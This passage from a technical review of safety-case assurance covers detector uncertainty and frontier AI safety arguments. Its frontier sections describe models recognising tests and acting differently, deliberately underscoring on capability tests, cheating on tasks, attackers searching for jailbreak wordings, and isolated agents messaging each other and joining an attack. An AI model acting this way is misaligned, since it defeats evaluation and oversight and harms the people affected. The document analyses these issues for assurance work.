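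### Statistical guarantees as evidence under ISO 21448

Researchers have applied conformal methods in several safety-related fields. In aviation, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines a prediction model, nearest-neighbour classification and conformal prediction. Earlier work on camera-based object detection includes an application to railway signals, but Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that the calibration and test data came from the same dataset. They examine what happens to a conformal guarantee in other conditions and how to address this in a safety analysis.

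Their detectors find cars in laser scans. A threshold rejects uncertain detections so that, averaged over scans, the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones stays below a limit. They select the threshold with Learn then Test in one condition, such as clear weather, and then test it unchanged in another, such as rain. The test has three main outcomes:

| Outcome | What the data show in the new condition | What follows |
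|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The detector meets the limit | Use the threshold, provided enough cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | The detector exceeds the limit | Select a new threshold, restrict the conditions of use or add protection elsewhere |
| Not determined | Neither | Record more independent data and treat the condition as not verified |

In one comparison, with a threshold selected for a 10% limit, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The detector still ranked wrong detections as more uncertain than right ones about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. A team that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the failure. Wrong detections were more common in rain and spread differently over the scans. Patel and Jung do not claim that these changes caused the failure, because the rainy recordings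 also differed in location and traffic.

Some thresholds met a stricter limit of 1% in a new condition, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so at least 71% would not have reached the planner. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects, since missing a car can be more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there.

The amount of independent data made the largest difference. When Patel and Jung counted every scan as independent, 168 of 240 tests had a definite outcome. But scans half a second apart show the same cars. When Patel and Jung instead counted each recorded sequence as one independent sample, only 5 tests had a definite outcome, all at the 10% limit. A 1% limit requires at least 299 independent sequences to select a threshold and 368 more to test it, even if no accepted detection is wrong. The larger of their two datasets had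 150 sequences for both tasks.

These were research detectors on public data, and the results did not support the release of a vehicle. The minimum-data calculation is still useful for any detector, because a team can do it before recording anything. The developers of the pedestrian detector could use it to decide how many separate drives to plan at night, in rain and in low sun.

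## Sources of uncertainty specific to general-purpose frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Developers have begun to write safety arguments for these models too. The classes of uncertainty that work for a pedestrian detector only partly fit frontier models, because those classes depend on four assumptions.

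| Assumption | Pedestrian detector | Frontier model | Uncertainty that appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is bounded | One yes-or-no answer per image, always through the same software | Its abilities depend on instructions, tools and surrounding software | Tests may not bring out everything the model can do |
| Being tested makes no difference | The same image gets the same answer in the laboratory and on the street | It may recognise a test and behave differently | Test behaviour may not carry over to use |
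| People can define the right answer | Someone is in the path or not, apart from disputed cases | People disagree about what counts as completing a long task | The measure may not track the claimed property |
| The operating domain is fixed | City streets, daylight, dry weather | Users add tools and find new uses, and attackers look for weaknesses | Conditions change after release, and adversaries and other agents adapt |

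### An argument from inability

Many safety arguments for frontier models claim that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if someone tries to use it that way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an "inability argument" for a system that many people can use for open-ended purposes. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work one out in detail for cyberattacks. Their template has three steps:

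1. Choose risk models. Each combines a threat actor, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers test at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. Choose proxy tasks. These are exercises in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The team also sets a threshold, for example the score that a cybersecurity apprentice would reach.
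3. Run the tests. If the model's score stays below the threshold, the developers conclude that it would not raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

The three kinds of assertion described earlier also apply here. The link between the low score and the test report is an asserted solution. The step from failing the exercises to being no help in a real attack is an asserted inference. The description of who will use the model and with what tools is an asserted context.

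Unlike the pedestrian detector, this model passes its test by scoring low, so anything that lowers its score by accident counts in favour of releasing it. This difference affects all of these sources of uncertainty.

### Scores that depend on the surrounding software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

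| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a safety argument included the claim that Astra scores below 70% on such games. All six results with the Standard harness would support the claim, and all six with the other harness would refute it.

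An older model showed a similar gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the leaderboard for one game got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI changed two settings. OpenAI investigated because the low scores were puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, but a team that needs a low score for its safety argument has less reason to question one.

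The assurance deficit is that nobody knows how well the model would score with the best software, tools and extra training an attacker could give it. A score above the threshold with any such help would be counter-evidence. Goemans and colleagues recommend looking for it through several rounds of better instructions, added tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), until no remaining failure looks accidental and more effort brings little improvement.

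They also suggest a cautious threshold, but how cautious is unclear. OpenAI's result might suggest setting the limit at a third of the score that would be dangerous. At low reasoning effort, though, Astra's score rose 5.6-fold, from 17.5% to 98.0%, so that margin would have been too small. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have private training examples that the developers lack.

The right harness depends on the claim. A fair comparison between models needs the same harness for each. TNW concedes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage broke this rule by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A claim that a model can't do something needs the harness that gives the highest score, even if nobody can use that harness with rival models.

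### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same in tests as it does outside them, although recognising a test does not prove that it behaves differently.

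The possible effect on a test result is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises, r its failure rate in real use and t its failure rate in recognised tests. If the unrecognised cases resemble real use, then:

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × r + a × t

Suppose a model fails in 5% of cases, except in tests it recognises, where it never fails. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the measured failure rate is 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is about 4.0%, so the developers would see an improvement although the model's behaviour in use had not changed. If it recognised 90%, the measured rate would be 0.5%.

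Dropping the cases that the model recognised as tests may not correct for this. The remaining cases may differ, for example by being shorter and simpler, and the model may recognise a test without showing it in its output. The team then does not know either a or t well enough to use the formula.

Some evidence suggests that tests before release miss failures that occur in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new ones. Ordinary gaps in coverage could explain these failures, since, as OpenAI points out, a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The failures therefore don't show that the model had recognised the earlier tests.

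The assurance deficit is that nobody knows whether the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests it recognises as tests. A clearly higher failure rate on similar tasks in real use would be evidence that it does not. A team can measure the rate of minor failures during a limited release, but it can't wait for catastrophic failures to happen, so the deficit will probably remain open for those.

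An inability argument is especially vulnerable to a model that deliberately scores badly. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement predates the 20.6% figure, so a new safety argument should not rely on it without fresh evidence.

### Measures that may not track the claim

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

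The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. A confidence interval around any one of them would not account for the choice of scoring rule, and further runs cannot settle that choice. It has to depend on what is being claimed. Someone who claims that the model can replace a programmer should count cheating as failure, since the work did not get done. Counting cheating as failure would be reckless when claiming that the model is incapable of a task, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task properly. Finding the shortcut may also be the kind of skill that a cyber-risk argument is about. The developers should fix the rule before they see the results, or they may choose whichever rule favors their claim.

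Even when a test has none of the flaws found in the benchmark audits described earlier, its score may measure the wrong thing. According to Goemans and colleagues, this could happen with the cyber template because evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, or because adding up scores may hide what the model can do when it combines several skills. The threshold is also doubtful, because volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers.

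Success on a benchmark can also mislead. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world tasks.

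In a cyber-risk argument, the deficit is in the asserted inference, because nobody knows whether a model that fails the exercises would also fail to help in a real attack. A controlled study would provide counter-evidence if non-experts using the model did a realistic task as well as apprentices, even though the model alone had scored below the threshold. Such studies are expensive, and Goemans and colleagues say that a lack of reliable ones makes an inability argument less credible.

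### Tools and uses that change after release

A frontier model can become more capable without being retrained, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with two new settings, whereas a pedestrian detector changes when its developers retrain it or replace the camera. Users also connect frontier models to web browsers, databases and other software, often after the developers have finished testing.

The deficit lies in an asserted context, because nobody knows which tools people will connect to the model or what it will be able to do with them. Developers can list the tools they tested and reopen the argument when an important new one appears. For example, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under European law, to reassess at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need an update. OpenAI must also revise a report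 if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

The second rule is more useful than the first because, without it, a new tool that appears the day after a review could go unexamined for almost six months. But the rule only helps with integrations that the company knows about, and a user who builds a private one has no duty to report it.

Release can also be irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety argument for an openly released model needs more foresight. The deficit record for such a model cannot list withdrawal as a response, so the developers have to close the important gaps before release.

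### Adversaries and other agents

Attackers undermine the use of an average failure rate because they search for a model's weaknesses, whereas conditions such as low sun occur regardless of where a detector is weakest. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests except for one wording in 10,000. If people chose their wordings at random, the failure rate would be 0.01%. An attacker who tries 30,000 independent wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, since 1 − 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.95. The attacker can then reuse that wording every time and share it with others.

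The safety contract in the earlier formula weights each input by its probability of occurring. When an adversary chooses the inputs, those probabilities depend on what the adversary has learned, including anything the developers have published about their tests. The resulting assurance deficit is that nobody knows how a capable attacker would use the model. Outside testers who try to break the model can provide evidence against the safety claim, but if they fail, that shows only that people with their skill, time and methods did not succeed.

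Other AI agents adapt too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. A test of one agent alone could not have measured how a group would behave. A safety argument that describes each agent as isolated needs a record for that context.

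Entirely new forms of attack are harder still. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional ones, which developers can test for, and novel ones, which they can't. For novel attacks, the argument relies on developers noticing them after release and responding in time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which the developers promise to detect any novel attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and take the model offline within another one, seven days in all.

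Barrett and colleagues identify a circular problem. Developers rely on detection because they cannot foresee the attacks, but some doubt about detection will remain because attackers try to stay hidden. The assurance method used in the paper requires developers to assess the risk from any remaining doubt, which they cannot do without knowing what the unforeseen attacks could do. The paper suggests relying more on resilience, meaning that people limit the damage whatever form the attack takes. That seems sensible, but developers can test resilience to unknown attacks only by using attacks they know.

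### Completeness claims and the arithmetic of confidence

The cyber template records eight defeaters, so it shows more of its weaknesses than a report of test scores would. It also contains completeness claims, which state that a list has nothing missing, and several of these are assumed without evidence. One such claim is that the developers have identified every important reason why a test might understate the model's ability. In a deficit record, these would be asserted inferences without a confidence argument.

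Another completeness claim is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks. This is true by definition, since "novel" means "not conventional". But it provides little reassurance, because it puts everything the developers cannot foresee into one branch of the argument.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence the seven-day claim deserves. It rests on seven judgements: one for the evidence behind each of the three promises, and four about whether the reasoning is sound. If the judgements are independent and each has probability p, the probability that all seven hold is p⁷. For 95% confidence in the claim, p must be 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead:

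confidence ≥ 1 − 7 × (1 − p)

This also requires about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues say that this bound assumes independence, but it holds even if the judgements are not independent, because the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. The seven-day claim is a small part of the whole argument. With 100 independent judgements, each would need a probability of about 99.95%.

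Probably no one could justify 99.3% confidence in the promise that executives will take a profitable model offline within a day. However, the calculation may be too pessimistic. The same team and budget may be behind all three promises, and if promises tend to hold or fail together, the chance that they all hold is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Every extra judgement also lowers the result, so a thorough argument scores worse than a careless one. Developers who used this number as a target would have a reason to record fewer deficits.

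Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model to estimate the probabilities. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini different expert roles and let them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. The results for seven of the template's eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%, and ten repetitions typically differed by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because copies of one model can share the same error, like the ensemble members that all output 99% for an unfamiliar vehicle. They also checked the method on 100 forecasting questions and found it better calibrated than a public forecasting site. However, those questions all had definite outcomes, and many doubts about a safety argument are never resolved in that way.

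They found the exercise more useful for improving the argument than for producing a number. To decide which defeater to investigate first, they advise considering how likely each one is to be true, how much of the argument it would damage and how much work it would take to settle. The same criteria would suit ordering deficit records.

### Safety cases for training

Inability arguments mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this treats a model as safe because its developers cannot find anything wrong with it. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. They also criticise the cyber template for attaching evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, with no argument for why that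 evidence is enough.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

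The guidelines directly address one of the five sources. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. A threshold defines when to record a deficit, but it is only as reliable as the measurement. A fall in the measured recognition rate could mean that the tests have become more realistic, or that the model recognises them as often but shows it less. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so changes in tools and uses are outside their scope.

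By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. Four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, have agreed to assess its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers their access well short of what OpenAI's chief executive pledged. But Apollo's published reports are to include the questions it could not assess, which would amount to a public list of assurance deficits. The detailed AMLAS templates do not require such a list.

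### Old categories in a harder form

Feakins and colleagues believe established safety assurance methods remain appropriate for frontier models, and most of the five sources have familiar counterparts. A harness that differs between test and use resembles one of the oldest examples of an assurance deficit, in which testers ran a different version of the software from the one in use. The dispute over cheating reflects a gap in the specification, as does the dispute over who counts as a pedestrian. New tools change the operating conditions, and the concept of dataset shift already covers many of the consequences.

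Barrett and colleagues propose a new class, "contextual doubt", for uncertainties outside the developer's control that affect safety. But they relate it to the operational design domain, which the 2011 concept of asserted context already covers.

Systems that recognise tests and behave differently during them existed before frontier models. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and changed how the engines ran. People had written that software, so an investigator could look for the instructions responsible. A trained model can behave the same way without anyone having intended it, and an investigator would have no line of code to look for.

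The case for new categories is stronger for test recognition and adversaries than for the other three sources. A pedestrian detector's miss rate for wheelchair users stays the same while engineers measure it, but a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, and an attacker who learns the result may change methods. Standard statistics assume that the population being sampled does not react to the sampling, which may be false for these two sources. Security engineers have long dealt with opponents who react, but ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse from its scope, and none of the classifications compared earlier has a class for them.

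New names for these doubts would still add little to a deficit record, because all five fit under the three kinds of assertion and the entry for counter-evidence works as before. Only the review trigger has to change. For test recognition and adversaries, it should include publication or repeated use of the test, since later models may learn from descriptions of the test and attackers can read them.

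## Deciding whether the remaining deficits are acceptable or cannot be assessed

No team can close every deficit before release, so someone has to decide which of the remaining ones are acceptable in the safety argument. Some deficits can't be assessed well enough to make that decision, and a team that treats them like the others accepts a risk without knowing its size.

### The 2011 acceptance test

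Hawkins and colleagues accept a remaining deficit if at least one of two claims holds. Either significant counter-evidence is sufficiently unlikely to exist, or the safety argument has an acceptably low sensitivity to the gap. For their hypothetical insulin pump, they offer a reason under each heading:

| Deficit | Why counter-evidence is unlikely | Why sensitivity is low |
|---|---|---|
| The word processor may have corrupted the design document | Users have reported no such faults | Testing and analysis of the finished pump would reveal a wrong document |
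| Patients may have altered their pumps | Patients are generally responsible, and nobody has reported tampering | The pump's own checks would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm |

The reasons in the last column are better. Patients who alter a pump may prefer not to report it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence unless somebody has looked for alterations.

In the running example, the record about wheelchair users fails both halves of the test, because the miss rate could be as high as 26% and a miss could kill someone. A different deficit might pass easily, such as a clock in the test log that could be wrong by 5 milliseconds. If the slowest answer took 60 milliseconds and the vehicle can tolerate 200, the team can accept the deficit without knowing whether the clock was wrong.

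Hawkins and colleagues also say that the effort a team spends on a deficit should reflect its risk, which experts judge from how the assertion could turn out false and how much damage that would do. A team should still close a minor deficit if the check takes five minutes.

Applying the test to one deficit at a time can overlook their combined risk. If a team accepts 20 independent deficits, each with a 5% chance of hiding serious counter-evidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. The threshold for "sufficiently unlikely" therefore has to depend on how many other deficits the team has accepted, as well as on the possible harm.

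### Four responses to a deficit that fails

Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with a deficit. For wheelchair users they could look like this:

- Change the design: add a radar that stops the vehicle for any obstacle, whatever it is.
- Change the operation: limit the vehicle to 20 kilometres an hour where wheelchair users are common.
- Change the safety argument: add an independent source of evidence, such as staged crossings run by an outside test centre.
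- Add evidence to the confidence argument: test the detector on 299 separate encounters.

The team learns nothing new about the detector from the first two responses, but they reduce the damage if it is poor at recognising wheelchair users, so they can satisfy the second half of the acceptance test. More test encounters address the first half, because they either reveal the counter-evidence or make its existence unlikely. Each response also creates a new gap, such as the overlap between radar and camera misses described earlier.

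### Several lines of evidence with one flaw

A team often accepts a deficit because other evidence would compensate for it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise checking whether separate lines of argument share an underlying deficit. They compare a shared deficit to a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

Suppose a labelling team overlooked most people behind parked cars in a set of 12,000 images. The developers use 10,000 of these images to test a detector, 1,000 to calibrate its confidence scores and 1,000 to set a monitor's alarm threshold. The detector learned from the same team's labels and misses the same people. The test counts those misses as correct answers, the scores appear well calibrated, and the alarm stays silent on the road. Because all three results depend on the same labelling error, their agreement is not additional evidence that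 the detector works.

If three lines of evidence each had an independent 5% chance of being seriously wrong, all three would be wrong in one case in 8,000. If errors in their shared labels were the only cause, all three would be wrong together in one case in 20.

The same objection applies to the pump example, because the tests would pass if the manufacturer built the pump from the corrupted document and the testers also took their expected results from it. A simple precaution is to record the dataset, labelling guide and responsible team for each item of evidence in the deficit log, then sort the log by each of these fields. A flaw shared by several items should have one record, linked to every claim point it affects.

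### Confidence as a calculation

Some researchers want to calculate how much such doubts should lower a test result. Herd and Burton use subjective logic, which represents an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r observations in favour of the claim and s against it:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

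The expected value is the belief plus half the uncertainty. Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, from which the team can read a 95% interval.

Herd and Burton use an operation called trust discounting to account for doubts about the evidence. They multiply both the belief and the disbelief by t, the belief that the evidence deserves trust, and the amount removed becomes uncertainty. They demonstrate this on a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall (the share of real cases that a component finds) of 98%. The lower end of the interval was 95.6% for the test alone and 94% after discounting for imperfect calibration. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use the same logic in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* to judge whether measured results meet a safety requirement.

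The formulas work the same way for labels and for the choice of test images. Suppose a pedestrian detector must have a recall of at least 98%. In a test, it recognises the pedestrians in 39,800 of 40,000 images. An audit finds that 997 of 1,000 labels are correct. The team is 99.5% confident that the test represents conditions on the road.

| After this step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower bound |
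|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Discount for labels | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Discount for representativeness | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

In the first step, 40,000 images leave almost no uncertainty. In the second, the audit gives a belief in the labels of 997 / 1,002, or 0.995. Multiplying the first row by this belief leaves the lower bound just above the 98% target. In the third, the team expresses its view of the test images as a belief of 0.99, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.01, which has an expected value of 99.5%. Multiplying by 0.99 takes the lower bound below the target, so the evidence no longer adequately supports the claim that the detector meets the requirement.

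The final opinion is about as uncertain as one based on a test of 131 images. Testing ten times as many images would leave the lower bound at 96.3%. The earlier example of deep shadow supports the general point that more test images may not reduce the uncertainty, but it does not show that 96.3% is the right amount of caution. Herd and Burton say that further empirical work is needed to show how well these distributions match the real statistical uncertainty.

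The 99.5% figure decided the outcome but has the least evidence to support it, because it is somebody's opinion, while the test result and the label audit are counts. The result also depends on how the team enters the figure. A belief of 0.995 with a disbelief of 0.005 and no uncertainty has the same expected value, but would give a recall of 99.0% and a lower bound of 97.2%.

It is more useful to work out how high the belief in representativeness would have to be for the detector to pass, which is about 99.9%. By the formula for counts, that would take almost 2,000 checks without a failure, and it is unclear what one "check" of representativeness would be. The team has learned that its case depends on an assertion it cannot support, which is a good reason to collect images from the road. Herd and Burton do something similar with the construction signs. They had no measurement of how well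 their data covered the operating conditions, so they tried several values. The lower bound on recall was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Graydon, one of Hawkins's co-authors, later examined with Holloway whether such calculations can be trusted. They reviewed twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report with a 2017 journal version. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and the rest used subjective logic's opinion triangle or related theories of evidence.

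Graydon and Holloway found that researchers usually support a technique with one worked example in which the result looks plausible. One example cannot show that the technique gives trustworthy results in general. Because a single implausible result is enough to cast doubt on a technique, they looked for such results and found them for nine of the twelve techniques. Where possible, they altered the proposers' own examples but kept the same rules and weights, so it is hard to argue that they misapplied the technique. They concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

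They also advise readers to try any new technique on extreme cases first. A later example from Herd and colleagues, about a recogniser of construction signs, contains such a case. The claim that the recogniser works well when its camera meets certain assumptions has an expected value of 97.9%, and the assumptions have an expected value of 91.1%. Nobody knows whether the vehicle has any safeguard for when the assumptions fail, so the researchers enter a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 1.

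The calculated expected value for the whole claim is 98%, as if the missing information made no difference. Ordinary probability, with the same expected values and 50% for the unknown safeguard, gives:

0.911 × 97.9% + 0.089 × 50% = 93.6%

The operation appears to fill the gap with a default rate derived from the case the researchers had measured. The lower bound falls to 89.6%, so a careful reader would notice the doubt, but someone who saw only the 98% would miss it.

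Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes, so they identify doubts about the evidence and put them into the argument. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 give numbers a smaller role. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on tools for that method, engineers should apply probabilities only to arguments they have already judged to be sound. The doubt about the top claim is then normally the sum of the doubts about the evidence. Assessors use this sum to track weak places and compare arguments, but do not base the overall decision on it. Supporters also claim that this approach escapes the published counterexamples, though that is easier than passing the controlled trials that Graydon and Holloway want.

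Their criticism seems to rule out using a calculated figure as the pass mark. It does not show that unaided judgement is better, since an experienced reviewer can also be confidently wrong. Calculations are easier to justify when a team uses them to find out which assumptions would change the conclusion if they were different.

### Four questions about whether a deficit can be assessed

Both halves of the acceptance test require a judgement that people are sometimes unable to make. Four questions help to identify these cases:

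1. Can the team tie the gap to one assertion? If not, it should first try to split the record.
2. Can anyone judge how likely counter-evidence is?
3. Can anyone trace the damage to the rest of the argument if the assertion is false?
4. Would some feasible observation close the gap?

If the answer to the second question is "no", the likelihood is unknown, but a team can still accept the deficit if the damage is known to be small. If the answers to the second and third are both "no", the team cannot apply the acceptance test, so the deficit cannot be assessed. If the answer to the fourth is "no", the gap will remain, so any acceptance needs a review trigger. The table applies the questions to the sources of uncertainty covered so far.

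| Source of the gap | One assertion? | Likelihood? | Damage? | Closing observation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, such as fog | Yes | Yes | Yes | A test in fog | Assessable |
| A small test | Yes | Yes | Yes | More independent images | Assessable |
| Few wheelchair users in the data | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Separate encounters | Assessable |
| Wrong labels | Yes | Yes, from an audit | Yes | Expert review | Assessable |
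| Unclear definition or requirement | Yes, once noticed | Yes, from split votes | Yes | None until somebody decides the rule | Assessable after the decision |
| Known triggering condition | Yes, with two records | Yes | Yes | Road recordings and staged tests | Assessable |
| Knocked or worn sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a sensitivity study | Inspection, repeated in use | Assessable for a time |
| Equal scores but different behaviour | Yes | For behaviours the team tests | For those behaviours | Only for those behaviours | Partly |
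| Changed mix of images | Yes | Yes, for today's roads | Yes | A random road sample | Assessable for a time |
| Changed right answers | Yes | Only for changes people know about | Yes, for those changes | Fresh labels | Partly |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Yes, with three records | For the kinds tested | For those kinds | None that covers every kind | Partly |
| Doubt about whether more data would help | Yes | Yes, from a small trial | Yes | Retraining with the new data | Assessable for one model |
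| Calibration and coverage | Yes, if split | For named groups | If misses are traced to hazards | Labels for each group | Partly |
| Hidden ability of a frontier model | Yes | Against the methods tried | Roughly | A high score refutes the claim, but no low score settles it | Partly |
| A benchmark that may not track the claim | Yes | From a controlled study | Yes | A realistic study, at high cost | Assessable at a price |
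| A model that recognises tests | Yes | Not reliably | For minor failures | None for catastrophic failures | Not for catastrophic failures |
| New tools and adaptive attackers | Yes, if split | For known tools and attacks | For those | None that covers future ones | Partly |
| Conditions nobody has thought of | No | No | No | No | Cannot be assessed |

"Partly" usually means the team should split the record. The team can assess the part about named groups, behaviours or attacks, and the rest belongs with the last row.

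### Conditions nobody has thought of

Ontological uncertainty, the last row, cannot be tied to one part of the argument, because an unknown condition could make the test unrepresentative, the description of operating conditions incomplete, or the inference to acceptable safety false. Nobody can judge how harmful the condition would be either, because tracing the harm requires knowing what happens. Discovering one such condition still leaves open whether there are others.

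Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they treat doubt about a model's accuracy as epistemic and doubt about its correctness as ontological, and they suggest that surprise at new behaviour is a sign of ontological uncertainty. They hold that a vehicle's developers can never completely dismiss ontological uncertainty in an unpredictable environment. Yet for the release decision, they suggest, among other things, arguing that it is "sufficiently low", which would require an estimate of what is still missing.

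### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians have a method for this, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a test fleet logs 2,000 unusual events, and engineers sort them into types such as "glare from a wet road" or "person carrying a mattress". Sixty of the types have occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next event belongs to a type not yet in the log is:

(number of types seen once) / (number of events) = 60 / 2,000 = 3%

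To see why, imagine removing one event from the log and checking whether its type still appears among the other 1,999. The type will be missing only if that event was its sole example, which is true of 60 of the 2,000 events. So 3% of the events were of a type not found among the others, and the next event should be of a new type about as often. This estimate has sampling error. If another 30 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%.

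The method assumes that events are independent draws from conditions that do not change. A summer log is therefore no evidence about winter, like the collision-free drive, and ten reports of the same street festival are not independent. The method also assumes that the fleet detects and records every kind of event equally well, so the monitoring bias described earlier would distort the estimate.

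The estimate also depends on how events are sorted into types. If one engineer groups all glare together and another separates it by season and road surface, the second will have more types with only one event, and so a higher estimate from the same log. A team should set the sorting rules before it counts.

Even when all this holds, the result is a rate that doesn't measure severity. If the fleet logs one unusual event every 50 kilometres and 3% of these are of a new type, it should meet a new type about every 1,670 kilometres. The vehicle would be intolerable if every new type caused a collision, but if only one in 10,000 did, collisions from this source would be about 16.7 million kilometres apart, well beyond the criterion of 3.85 million used earlier. The 3% is compatible with both cases, and the logged events are a poor guide to severity because undiscovered conditions may be of a different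 kind.

The estimate still helps the team judge how complete the search is. If it falls from 3% to 0.5% as the fleet keeps driving, the team knows that more recording under the same conditions will bring fewer discoveries. If it stays at 3%, a claim that the search is nearly complete would be false. The estimate partly answers the second of the four questions but doesn't help with the third.

### Narrowing the domain, staging the release or declining the claim

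A team that cannot assess a deficit can still limit what depends on it. It can narrow the operating domain, but the restriction has to be broad to work against unknown conditions. Excluding rain removes a condition that people already know about, and "daylight and dry weather" still admitted the low sun. Keeping the vehicle on one short route removes many conditions at once, including some that nobody could name. The team can also lower the vehicle's speed. Going from 50 to 20 kilometres an hour cuts both the braking distance and the energy of an impact to about a sixth, whatever caused the detector to fail.

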